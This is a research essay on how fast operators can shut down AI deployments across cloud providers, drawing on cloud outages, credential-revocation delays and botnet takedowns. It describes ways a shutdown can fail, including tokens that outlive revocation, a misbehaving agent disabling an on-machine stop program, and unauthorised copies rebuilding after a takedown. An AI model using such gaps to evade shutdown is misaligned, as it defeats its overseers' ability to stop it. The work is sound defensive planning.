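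4. Revoke credentials, including any that agents hold for other companies' systems.
5. Remove network routes, so that anything still running can't reach the outside world.
6. Lock the weights, for example by disabling the encryption key that servers need to read the file. Running copies already have the weights in memory, so this only prevents new ones.

The order matters most when removing network routes. Kubernetes can't end a copy on a machine it can't reach, so removing the routes too early may leave copies running with no way to stop them. Revoking every credential at once can also lock out the responders. It usually makes sense to send the first four commands together, using an account that the revocation doesn't affect, and to remove the routes once the copies have ended. If an agent is attacking somebody, though, cutting it off immediately is probably worth losing contact with it.

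### Permissions that outlast the order

Revoking a credential is often the slowest step, because a large cloud keeps its permission records in many data centres and a change takes time to reach them all. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* (updated August 2026), an account may still be able to use a role that an administrator has just removed. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* also describes a possible delay. Figures for Microsoft's Azure are available in an answer on the company's forum, Microsoft Q&A, and in Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which describes a faster system for urgent events such as the deletion of an account.

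| Source | Change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Edit an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud | Remove an account from a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| AWS | Update a policy | Possibly a few minutes |
| Microsoft Q&A | Remove a role on Azure | Up to 10 minutes |
| Microsoft Q&A | Change a managed identity's groups or roles | Possibly several hours |
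| Microsoft | Cut off a session after an urgent event, in applications that support this | Almost immediate, but up to 15 minutes |

A managed identity is an account that Azure gives to a program instead of a person, so an AI agent on Azure might well use one. Revoking that agent's access can be slow because, according to Microsoft, the services behind these accounts cache information for around 24 hours. On Google Cloud, the delay depends largely on how the operator set up its agents' access, which it can decide long before an emergency. Removing an agent from a group could take hours to work, whereas editing the policy directly usually takes two minutes.

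Tokens cause a separate delay. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that many Microsoft tokens carry their own permissions, expiry time and digital signature. The server that receives one checks the signature and expiry time, but doesn't check with Microsoft's identity system whether anyone has since revoked the account. The token can therefore keep working until it expires, even after the account is revoked.

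These tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Where Microsoft's faster system is in use, they can last up to 28 hours, because servers are notified of urgent events and no longer depend on expiry. This makes revocation quicker unless a notification fails to arrive, in which case it can take much longer than before. A managed identity's token can also outlive the identity, and Azure's own permission system will keep accepting it until it expires, according to EntraDiff's *Managed Identities Faq* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation.

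AWS handles this better because it checks permissions every time a program uses a temporary credential. Removing the permissions works even if the credential has hours left, and some last up to 36 hours. However, AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that cancels only a role's existing sessions and any that start in the next 30 seconds or so. An agent that can still request a new session would regain its access within about a minute, unless responders also remove the role's permissions. The button doesn't affect long-term keys either.

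### A prepared switch still takes time

During its outage of 12 June 2025, Google needed 40 minutes to use an off switch it already had. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's report. Two weeks before the outage, engineers had added a new check to the system that approves requests to Google's cloud, along with a "red button" to turn the check off. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields, which crashed the approval system.

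The faulty policy reached every region within seconds. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40. One large region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database.

The 40 minutes Google took to diagnose the fault, prepare the red button and roll it out are a better guide to shutdown than the slow recovery in us-central1, because halting copies reduces the load on a cloud. Google's network had carried the faulty policy around the world in seconds, so network delay accounted for almost none of that time. An operator that had tested its stop command and knew what to stop should be faster. But Google's engineers were working on a system they had built, and few operators have comparable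 staff.

On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that all its Gemini models share, and the filter began to run short of capacity. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an automatic alert reached engineers at 4:54 a.m. Pacific time. They reversed the change and added capacity, and service was fully restored at 6:35, an hour and 41 minutes after the alert. Many requests failed while the filter was overloaded, which suggests that a filter shared by every copy of a model would be a good place to block it.

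### Machines that run but can't be changed

The AWS outage that began late on 19 October 2025 is the clearest example of a control plane failing while customers' machines kept running. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a fault in the address records of a database in Northern Virginia. Many other AWS services depend on that database, including the system that manages the physical servers. This system must renew its link with each server every few minutes. If a link expires, the system must re-establish it before it can change the state of the machines on that server. AWS calls this link a lease, but customers' machines don't need it to keep running, and they continued normally when the links expired.

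The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and AWS didn't restore its links with every server until 5:28 a.m., 5 hours 40 minutes later. It had repaired the database by 2:25 a.m., but so many servers then needed new links that the attempts timed out before the system could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to work one out.

AWS doesn't report how many attempts to stop machines failed. Some machines terminated during the event, though the resulting network changes spread slowly. For more than 14 hours, customers of AWS's Kubernetes service also had delays in scaling their clusters. Stopping a program by setting its number of copies to zero is a form of scaling, but the delays may have mainly affected customers who wanted more copies.

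Two Google outages in 2026 show other ways a stop command could fail. On 20 August, maintenance on fibre-optic cables caused congestion between data centres in Oregon, though other regions were unaffected. Google Cloud (2026) reports that both control planes and data planes had problems for 2 hours 22 minutes, and that the affected services included permissions, encryption keys and monitoring. An operator there might have struggled to revoke credentials or lock the weights, and might not have known whether either command had worked.

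On 20 October 2026 a London data centre lost power. According to Google Cloud, customers with Kubernetes clusters spread across the region then had more trouble than usual deleting them, because of reduced capacity and heavier demand. Some data-processing jobs in the affected data centre responded to cancellation requests only after power returned.

### Responders locked out

A responder also has to log in, and the same fault can prevent that. During the AWS outage, many customers had trouble signing in to the management console for about an hour and a half. Customers who used the root credential, an account's most powerful, got errors in other regions too. For nearly three hours, customers couldn't open a support case. In an emergency, an operator's stop command might therefore have failed while the operator was also unable to log in or ask AWS for help.

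Google's customers had similar problems in June 2025. The outage took down Google's status page, so the first official notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. GitLab's *Incident Review* records attempts to reach Google support before that notice.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 went further, disconnecting the company's data centres around the world. Facebook (2021) explains that an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on its private network. The command cut the data centres' connections because a bug in a safety tool kept the tool from blocking it. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, which also broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate.

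Facebook's separate network for emergencies was also down. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. Facebook had regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never its entire backbone network.

In the Facebook outage, a single command disconnected the whole company very quickly, which shows that an operator that owns its network can cut it off worldwide. The engineers also lost remote access to the machines, however. If those machines had been running a misbehaving AI system, the command would have isolated it, but responders would have had to travel to the buildings to halt it.

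### Suspending or deleting an account

A provider can act faster than its customer because it can suspend the whole account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that in May 2026 an automated action at Google wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software on Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware. The suspension took everything Railway ran on Google offline.

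The software on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, and it stayed reachable for a while because Railway's network had cached the routes to it. Those routes came from a system hosted at Google, and they began to expire about 15 minutes after the suspension. Eventually customers couldn't reach anything Railway hosted, although much of it was still running. An AI agent in that position might have carried on, since a program that loses incoming traffic may still be able to send requests.

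Google restored Railway's suspended account within about 20 minutes of Railway's first alert, but the disruption lasted roughly eight hours because disks, machines and networks had to recover separately. InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway's customers couldn't access their database backups during the disruption. Suspension is a quick way to stop everything on one provider, but a false alarm can disrupt service for a working day.

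Deleting an account's resources is even more drastic. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted part of the systems of UniSuper, a large Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's later review, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), says that the deleted system was in one region, spread across two zones. This corrects an earlier joint statement with Google (UniSuper, 2024), which said that UniSuper had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion had affected both. A Google employee had left a field blank when setting up the system, which gave it an unintended one-year term. When the year ended, the software deleted it without warning.

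UniSuper's duplicates protected it against a broken data centre, but not against a valid command that covered both sites. Its backups survived in Google's separate storage service and with another provider, and staff used them to restore the system over several days. In an AI shutdown, backups like these would leave usable copies of the weights after a deployment was deleted. Responders therefore need to lock each stored copy separately, and they should generally avoid deleting anything because they may need the evidence.

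### Why reliable clouds are hard to stop

In October 2025, customers benefited from static stability, a design that keeps machines running without the control plane. If each machine in Northern Virginia had needed continuous approval to run, the database fault could have taken far more of the internet offline. Instead, each machine kept following its last valid instruction. In a shutdown, responders are trying to change that instruction, which is to run.

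Changes to permissions can also take effect late. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reproduces AWS's messages about a December 2023 fault that delayed changes to accounts and policies. Existing permissions kept working, so most customers would hardly have noticed. But if someone had tried to revoke an agent's access during the fault, the agent would have kept its old permissions until the delayed change took effect.

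Fixes made after an outage can make an AI system even harder to stop. Google promised in 2025 that the approval system behind the June failure would "fail open", meaning it would let requests through when one of its checks breaks, and that it would spread global data gradually so engineers could catch mistakes. Railway is changing its network so that losing one cloud no longer makes the others unreachable. These changes make sense for ordinary customers, but a stop command that relied on one of Google's checks might have no effect if the check failed, and one sent with the global data would arrive more slowly.

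A provider could avoid much of this conflict by giving emergency stops their own route, which would fail closed and skip the gradual rollout. That route would need strict limits on who could use it and what they could change, since a fast global command spreads mistakes just as quickly, as the CrowdStrike update did.

### The stop time for 400 copies

These figures make it possible to work out a stop time for the hypothetical deployment of 400 copies, in which the company runs the copies on providers A and B and a licensee runs those on C. The calculation assumes that:

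- staff take 60 minutes from the first warning to the decision, the longest that OpenAI's new pause rule normally allows;
- the company then needs 5 minutes to log in and send prepared commands to A and B together;
- the company takes 30 minutes to reach the licensee, which agrees to help and then needs the same 5 minutes;
- every copy ends within 5 minutes of the command;
- both companies know about all their copies, and nothing restarts them.

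With working controls, the copies on A and B stop 60 + 5 + 5 = 70 minutes after the warning. Those on C stop after 60 + 30 + 5 + 5 = 100 minutes, which is therefore the stop time. The decision takes 60 of those minutes. If persuading the licensee took three days, as in the earlier version of this example, the time spent inside the clouds would hardly matter.

Now suppose B's control plane fails at the moment of the decision and stays down for 5 hours 40 minutes, the time AWS needed to restore its links with every server. The command to B can't get through until 60 + 340 = 400 minutes after the warning. Sending it and ending the copies takes another 10 minutes, so the stop time rises to 410 minutes, or 6 hours 50 minutes.

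With a separate way to reach the machines on B, responders could stop the copies there much sooner. Suppose they wait 10 minutes for confirmation of the normal command, take 5 minutes to open the separate route, and need another 5 to shut the machines down. The copies on B then end after 85 minutes, and C is again the slowest.

| | Controls working | B's control plane down | B down, with a separate route |
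|---|---|---|---|
| 240 copies on A | 70 min | 70 min | 70 min |
| 120 copies on B | 70 min | 410 min | 85 min |
| 40 copies on C | 100 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| Stop time | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 50 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Running time after the warning | 487 copy-hours | 1,167 copy-hours | 517 copy-hours |

The stop time doesn't include jobs that an agent has started on other systems. Suppose one of C's agents gave such a job a token that the receiving server checks by itself. The licensee's command goes out 95 minutes after the warning, and the revocation finishes spreading at 102 minutes. A token issued just before the revocation finished spreading and valid for 90 minutes would work until 192 minutes after the warning, about an hour and a half after the last copy had ended. A 28-hour token could work until the following day.

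If B's control plane were down for ten hours a year, the chance of finding it down at a random time would be about 0.11%, or one in 900. That figure fits an ordinary day better than an AI incident, when the AI itself could cause the outage. In July, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and a serious attack on a cloud could damage the controls that responders need. Published reports also understate how often controls fail, because AWS commits to a public account only when an issue has a broad and significant impact.

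### Preparing a second way to stop

The most useful preparation is probably a set of emergency credentials that can only stop things. With them, responders could block requests, reduce the number of copies, remove permissions and disable keys, but not start anything or read customers' data. A thief could still use them to cause an outage. At least two people should hold the credentials for each provider, and the company should store them outside its normal log-in system. AWS's customers found in October 2025 that a root password alone isn't enough.

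Responders also need a route to the machines that avoids the control plane. One option is a small program on each machine that listens for a signed stop order from a server hosted by a different provider. It should shut down the whole machine, because Kubernetes runs its own program on each machine that restarts failed copies even when it can't reach the rest of the orchestrator. Shutting machines down from inside would probably have worked during the AWS outage, although AWS's records might have been wrong for a while afterwards. However, a misbehaving agent with full control of the machine could disable the stop program, so the program mainly protects against failed controls.

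The company could also send every request to the model through a gateway that doesn't depend on the providers running the copies. Closing the gateway would leave the copies idle even if B's control plane was down, but only if requests couldn't reach them another way. An agent running beside the model on the same provider might call it directly, so the company would have to block that connection in advance.

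Facebook's experience shows that a backup route may share more with the main one than its designers realise. The two should use separate address records, network connections and log-in systems, and staff must be able to read the backup's instructions during an outage.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage when revocation fails. AWS allows tokens as short as 15 minutes, and an agent that can't get a new one loses access when its current token expires. But healthy services would lose access just as quickly if the system that issues tokens broke down. AWS's token service had errors for 88 minutes at the start of the October 2025 outage. If every renewal had failed during that time, all programs with 15-minute tokens would have lost access, compared with about 12% of those with 12-hour tokens (88 ÷ 720). An operator could reasonably use short tokens for agents that can spend money or change other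 people's systems, and longer ones for less dangerous work.

### A test with the controls switched off

No published test measures how quickly an operator can stop a model on several clouds when one provider's controls have failed. An operator could run such a test on a small deployment that used the same software, accounts and providers as its main service. At an unannounced time, the organisers would pick one provider at random, block normal log-in and control-plane access to it, and order a full stop.

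Observers would record when the last request got an answer, when the last copy stopped running, when another system last accepted one of the agents' tokens, and when the last network traffic left the machines. They should keep watching for at least two days, since some temporary credentials last 36 hours and a forgotten schedule could restart a copy overnight. The operator would need 29 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that at least 90% of such stops would finish within the time limit, and would have to restart the count after any major change to the software.

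Blocking a customer's access only imitates a real outage, because the provider's own systems still work. In a better test, the provider would switch off the control plane in a region it keeps for testing, ideally along with its log-in and support systems. If the stop time stayed under two hours in those conditions, a control-plane failure would no longer be a good reason to doubt that operators can stop the copies they control. If it rose to six or seven hours, as in the example, the observers' records would show which step was held up until the control plane returned.

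## Do distributed networks stay down after a takedown?

An operator can rehearse stopping copies of an AI system on machines it rents, but copies on thousands of strangers' machines are a different problem. The longest record of stopping software on other people's machines comes from almost 20 years of botnet takedowns. These usually take effect within days, but many of the networks come back, some within weeks and others after most of a year.

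### Four ways to take down a botnet

A bot, the program on a hijacked computer, does little on its own. It periodically contacts a command server and carries out the orders it finds there. Most takedowns attack that link because a few servers are easier to reach than a million computers whose owners haven't noticed anything wrong.

The most direct method is to take away the server. Police can seize it with a warrant, or the company hosting it can disconnect it, but the botnet's controller may rent another. In 2008, network companies cut off McColo, a hosting firm that several large botnets depended on. Spam fell by about two-thirds, but *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) reports that it returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts.

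Bots usually find their server through a domain name, so investigators can have a registrar point that name at a computer the investigators control, called a sinkhole. The bots then report to the investigators, who can count them and warn the owners of the infected computers. Some malware resists this by computing a long list of new domain names every day. Investigators then have to block every name on the list, because the controller needs to register only one to reach the bots.

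Once the bots connect to the investigators' server, the investigators can send them a command to stop or delete themselves. This needs firm legal backing, because it means running commands on the computers of people who never agreed to it. Police can also arrest the botnet's operator, which leaves the bots in place but removes the person most likely to rebuild the network.

These methods work best when a botnet has central servers. Andriesse's *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* describes how criminals first added spare servers, so that bots could switch when one went down, and then stopped using servers altogether. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of some other bots, and the bots pass orders among themselves. Responders have to join the network and replace the entries in each bot's list with their own machines, until the controller's orders no longer get through.

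*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) covers twelve variants of these botnets, whose families had lasted between eight months and five years. Design explained only part of the difference in lifespan. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived, although responders could have redirected it fairly easily. Several others could recover from an initially successful attack through a backup channel.

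Rossow and colleagues also found that the usual way of counting bots could underestimate a botnet's size by a factor of about 100. Investigators often request a list of other bots from each known bot, then repeat the process with the bots on those lists. Planting a decoy in the network and waiting for bots to contact it revealed far more of them. A team that searched for AI copies by following the links from one to the next might miss a similar share.

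### Takedowns from 2009 to 2024

| Botnet | Who acted, and on what authority | Method | Immediate effect | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Security companies and domain registries, mostly by voluntary agreement | Blocked the domains that the malware computed each day | Controllers lost their main channel | No comeback, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
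| Coreflood, April 2011 | FBI, with orders from a federal court in Connecticut | Seized five servers and 29 domains, then sent a stop command | Daily contacts from infected US machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in about ten days | Nothing significant |
| GameOver Zeus, June 2014 | Police in more than ten countries and security companies, with US civil and criminal court orders | Replaced the bots' peer lists and blocked backup domains | Controllers lost between 500,000 and a million machines | A smaller, redesigned version within about six weeks |
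| TrickBot, October 2020 | Microsoft and partners, with a civil court order in Virginia; US Cyber Command separately | Disabled servers | 120 of 128 known servers disabled within about a week | Active again within weeks, and ran until early 2022 |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police in eight countries, under their national laws | Seized servers, redirected bots, made two arrests and sent an uninstall command | Police controlled the network | Rebuilt in November 2021 |
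| QakBot, August 2023 | FBI and police in six other countries, with US search warrants | Redirected bots and sent an uninstaller | FBI identified over 700,000 infected machines | Small new campaigns in December 2023 |
| Six malware families, May 2024 (Operation Endgame) | Police in several countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust | Disabled over 100 servers, took over 2,000 domains and made four arrests | All six disrupted | One of them, Bumblebee, by October 2024 |

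The Conficker group isolated the botnet without halting it. Later versions of the malware generated 50,000 domain names a day, and the group had to keep blocking them all with help from registries around the world. It failed to block Conficker's peer-to-peer backup, which the controllers used to send out an update in April 2009. They eventually abandoned the botnet, but the infected machines kept checking for instructions for years.

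The Coreflood takedown came closer to shutting the network down. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011) describes how the FBI replaced the seized servers with new ones that sent the malware a command to disable itself. The command worked only until the infected computer restarted, so the servers had to resend it after each restart. The FBI later removed the malware from about 19,000 computers with their owners' written consent.

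TrickBot's operators rebuilt the network during the takedown by adding 59 servers. Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of them, which brought the total disabled to 94% of the known servers, but the infected machines could still receive commands from the servers that remained.

The surviving TrickBot machines also undid part of the takedown of Emotet, a botnet whose operators did business with TrickBot's. Police had deleted Emotet from infected computers in April 2021, but that November, computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet.

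### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered quickly from the loss of its domains. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes a May 2025 legal action in a federal court in Georgia that led to about 2,300 domains being removed or blocked. In *Lumma infostealer malware returns after law enforcement disruption*, forum user KnownStormChaser later relayed a report that the service was gradually resuming. Lumma's controllers said their central server had been remotely wiped but not seized. DanaBot, which Operation Endgame disrupted, also in May 2025, returned with a new version six months later, according to Daily Security Review's *DanaBot Resurfaces with New Windows Variant Six Months After Takedown*.

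Police acted twice in 2026 against StealC, another password-stealing program. Eurojust reported that police disabled 326 servers and 142 domains between 15 and 19 June, in an action against StealC and two other malware services. Microsoft obtained court orders in parallel through a lawsuit in Florida. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police disabled another 102 StealC servers in November. Either the criminals had set up these servers since June or investigators had missed them the first time. A count of StealC's servers shortly after the June action would have shown which explanation was right.

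Infected computers are harder to find than servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026), Microsoft linked StealC and a companion program, Amadey, to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, and identified over 18,000 victim computers during the takedown. If those figures are comparable, investigators identified about one infected computer in eight.

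The largest recent takedown was in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes warrants to seize the servers and domains of four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had together hijacked over three million devices such as webcams and home routers. Canada and Germany acted against the suspected controllers at the same time. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running KimWolf. KrebsOnSecurity had publicly named him in February.

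By then, a version of Kimwolf that was harder to take down already existed. Unit 42 (2026), a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on 3 February and concluded that the developers had redesigned Kimwolf in response to two takedowns in December 2025. The new version looks up its server's address in a public record that no registrar controls. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* notes that a different group may have made it. The redesign suggests that the December takedowns did enough damage to prompt changes but didn't stop development. It doesn't prove that Kimwolf recovered from the March action, because Unit 42's dated evidence ends in February.

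Sality was the most resilient botnet that Rossow and colleagues studied in 2013, and its peer-to-peer version ran for 18 years. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company, working with police and other partners, cut over 15,000 infected machines off from their controller on 31 August 2026. Each bot checked every 40 minutes whether the machines on its list were still online, and accepted any machine that answered correctly. CrowdStrike used those checks to replace the genuine entries with its own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that American agencies seized domains, while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe.

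The Sality operation shows that responders can cut off even a long-lived peer-to-peer network. This was easier because Sality's controller couldn't update the way the bots communicated, so every weakness was permanent. It also helped that the network had shrunk from its peak, which Europol put at up to a million machines, according to CircleID. CrowdStrike published its account right after the operation, too early to show whether the effect lasts. The malware remains on the machines until their owners remove it, and neither CrowdStrike nor the Justice Department mentions an arrest.

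### Measuring what a takedown misses

Nadji and colleagues built a way to check whether a takedown covered enough of a botnet. They started with the domains named in the court papers and searched historical internet records for related ones. They then compared how often computers looked up each group:

ratio = median daily lookups of the related domains ÷ median daily lookups of the domains in the takedown

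A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed a lot. Counting only related domains that known malware had used, the researchers found ratios of 0.91 for the 2011 takedown of the Kelihos botnet and 0.98 for a 2012 takedown of Zeus botnets, so both had covered most of the known traffic. They found a ratio of 13.8 for the 2012 takedown of 3322.org, a domain service that the Nitol botnet used. Microsoft had redirected the harmful addresses within that service, but the malware also used domains elsewhere.

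A broader search finds more of the botnet but also more unrelated domains. When the researchers included every domain that had recently shared an internet address with the Zeus botnets, the ratio rose to 14, but only about 3% of those domains looked malicious. An AI shutdown that cut off every account or machine linked to a suspect copy would have the same problem.

The researchers also predicted that redirecting domains would be enough to disable 42 of 45 active botnets, though nobody tested this. One of the researchers worked for Damballa, the security company that supplied the main data and whose technology chief publicly criticised other companies' takedowns. The team repeated part of the analysis with a separate database, which partly addresses the concern that this connection biased the results. A more basic limitation is that the ratio measures coverage only at the time of the takedown.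 Kelihos scored well but came back because its malware had a peer-to-peer backup.

### How long the effect lasts

The best measurements of what happens after a takedown come from the related market for booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed two rounds of police seizures of booter domains and had access to the traffic that arrived at the seized domains.

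On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back under new domains, with a median delay of 19 hours. On 5 May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first round. All 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. But the replacement sites from the first round attracted 80–90% less traffic than the originals.

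The number of attacks recovered anyway. The researchers used four sources of data and a statistical model that allowed for trends and seasons. Converting the model's coefficients into percentages gives these changes in weekly attacks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Source of data | First round, December 2022 | Second round, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | −39% (−62% to −3%) | +27% (−27% to +121%) |
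| AmpPot, another network of decoys | −43% (−63% to −13%) | −33% (−58% to +9%) |
| Netscout's customers, for the type of attack that booters mostly sell | −16% (−26% to −4%) | +3% (−10% to +17%) |
| Booters' own published totals | −13% (−20% to −5%) | 0% (−9% to +9%) |

All four sources show a drop in attacks after the first round of takedowns, and none shows a clear effect from the second. The first drop lasted at most about six weeks. Even a 43% reduction for six weeks would prevent only about 5% of a year's attacks. The true effect may be smaller, because the number of attacks often drops around Christmas without any takedown.

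Two booters that together accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, and new ones opened. The seizures closed individual booters, but their customers still wanted attacks. The seizures also drove out the less committed owners first. Nearly half of the booters seized in the first round never returned, whereas the second round mostly hit owners who had already rebuilt once.

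The study is a better guide to the market for attacks than to a single botnet, because a booter can return as soon as its owner buys a domain and restores the website. That is much less work than infecting a million machines again.

### Why some takedowns last

Responders took down the Kelihos botnet three times with much the same peer-to-peer technique, so comparing the results is the nearest thing to an experiment. After the first takedown, in September 2011, new variants soon appeared. After the second, in March 2012, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). During the third, in April 2017, Spanish police also arrested its Russian controller, Peter Levashov, and Kelihos didn't return. The arrest is the obvious explanation, but other things had also changed in the five years since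 the second takedown.

Arresting a network's operators is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep it down. GameOver Zeus never regained its former size, even though the man American prosecutors accused of running it remained free in Russia. Emotet came back despite two arrests in Ukraine, perhaps because police hadn't caught its most important operators.

Arresting the controller achieves even less when anyone can get the code. The developers of Mirai, malware that hijacks cameras and routers, published its source code in 2016 and pleaded guilty the following year. Variants are still spreading. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, links one network that the FBI and Google disrupted in July 2026 to infections by Mirai variants. A US court authorised a takedown of a botnet running another variant, Moobot, in 2024, but Lake (2026), in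 *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, reports a server holding Moobot's source code and records of active attacks. Downloadable AI weights would probably cause the same problem, because shutting down one group's copies doesn't stop another group from downloading the weights.

Cleaning the infected machines seems to delay a network's return. TrickBot's controllers kept their infected machines and were active again within weeks. Police sent uninstall commands to the machines infected with Emotet and QakBot. Emotet then took about ten months to reappear, and QakBot about three and a half. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but the explanation is plausible because a controller who loses every machine has to start again from nothing. Cleaning can also slow new infections. In June 2026 police cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites that had been spreading the SocGholish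 malware, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* (2026).

When responders didn't act everywhere at once, TrickBot's controllers had time to add servers and Kimwolf's developers had time to redesign their malware. The case for simultaneous takedowns rests on these examples, and no study compares simultaneous takedowns with staggered ones. Responders also can't expect to find everything on the first day, so they need to keep looking. Microsoft has filed around 40 cases against cybercrime and hostile states since 2008. Its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes tracking how criminals rebuild after a court order and removing their new infrastructure too.

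The famous cases are also misleading, because agencies announce a takedown on the day it happens, when the results look best, and researchers notice a botnet's return more readily if it keeps its old name. If QakBot's controllers had moved to entirely different malware, the takedown would look like a success.

### Unauthorised AI copies compared with bots

We can learn little from botnets about shutting down the copies an operator runs itself, because the operator already holds the accounts and keys. Botnets are more relevant to unauthorised copies on other people's machines, but the two differ in several ways.

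The most important difference between botnets and AI agents is that bots depend on commands from a controller. Sality's bots are still running, but their controller can't send them new commands. An AI agent with its own copy of the weights and a task to finish can continue without commands from anyone. Redirecting messages between copies of the agent might stop them from coordinating, but wouldn't halt any of them. The uninstall commands against Emotet and QakBot also worked because the bots executed them. A misbehaving AI system might not, so responders would have to control the machines it runs on.

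However, many agents don't hold their own weights and instead call a hosted model for each decision. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that uses the hosted model Grok to choose from a set of predefined actions. Grok's developer, xAI, could remove that ability by closing the accounts involved, although the rest of the malware would remain. If an agent relies on a hosted model for everything, the company running the model can stop the agent, just as investigators can stop a botnet when they control its only server. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June suggests that such a company can act within hours.

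The hardware that large models need also makes the responders' job easier. Kimwolf runs on television boxes, but a model with 5,000 gigabytes of weights would fill the memory of 313 home computers with 16 gigabytes each, and those computers would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every fragment of text they produced. Unauthorised copies of such a model would probably have to run in data centres, using rented, stolen or hijacked accounts.

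Renting machines leaves records, but someone has to be willing to investigate them. Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure* covers RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers used for fraud. Microsoft went to court in Britain partly because a British provider hosted some of RedVDS's machines. Even a rental business that catered to criminals depended on an ordinary company that a court could reach. But RedVDS's customers would have appeared in its own records rather than the British provider's, and the provider may have seen only one large, apparently normal client.

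### A takedown with nobody to arrest

A takedown could be more or less likely to last if the AI system has no human controller. Booters came back because their owners made money from them. If an AI system spread by accident and nobody profited from it, there might be no one to rebuild it, and a reasonably thorough takedown could be permanent.

If the copies themselves could rebuild, the outlook would be worse. Fear of arrest seems to have deterred some booter owners. One wrote, the day after the first seizures, that the business was risky and that more police action was coming. The threat of prison wouldn't deter a model. Rebuilding might also be faster. When nine booters returned from their second seizure, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working website was an hour, but the median delay since the seizure was 27 hours. People probably spent much of that delay noticing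 the seizure, deciding what to do and making arrangements. Software already running elsewhere could skip most of those steps.

Hacking networks that work for governments are partly comparable to AI systems without a human controller, because in both cases the police have no controller they can arrest. In September 2026, the United States seized domains belonging to two Chinese espionage systems, which were easy to disrupt because they relied on fixed domain names (Uren, 2026). Uren still expects Beijing to keep using such networks because they are too useful to give up. Responders might likewise have to plan for repeated takedowns of a persistent AI system.

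The lack of a human operator could also complicate legal action. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the public notice of its lawsuit in Florida, addresses five unidentified defendants as "John Does 1-5". A company can sue criminals this way before it knows who they are, but only on the assumption that they are people. Seizure warrants target servers and domains, so they may be easier to adapt to an AI system.

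### Evidence that would separate the two differences

Hardware and billing records should make AI copies easier to remove than bots, but the copies could be more likely to return because there is no one to arrest. Existing cases can't show which effect matters more, because no public record describes a takedown of AI copies that had spread by themselves.

Criminals already use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models, and providers know when each theft began and when somebody noticed it. If providers published those times and the size of each bill, outsiders could judge how well billing records help detect unauthorised copies of AI systems. Such copies would have little time to spread if the victim or provider usually noticed within a day, even when only one server was involved, but the records would be much less reassuring if small thefts typically lasted for weeks.

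Testing the other difference requires an experiment. Researchers could build a sealed network of test machines and run a harmless program on it to stand in for the copies. In half of the trials, the machines would produce ordinary billing records for the responders to use. Software would try to restore the program after each takedown in half of the trials with billing records and half of those without. The researchers would count the active machines a day, a month and six months after the takedown.

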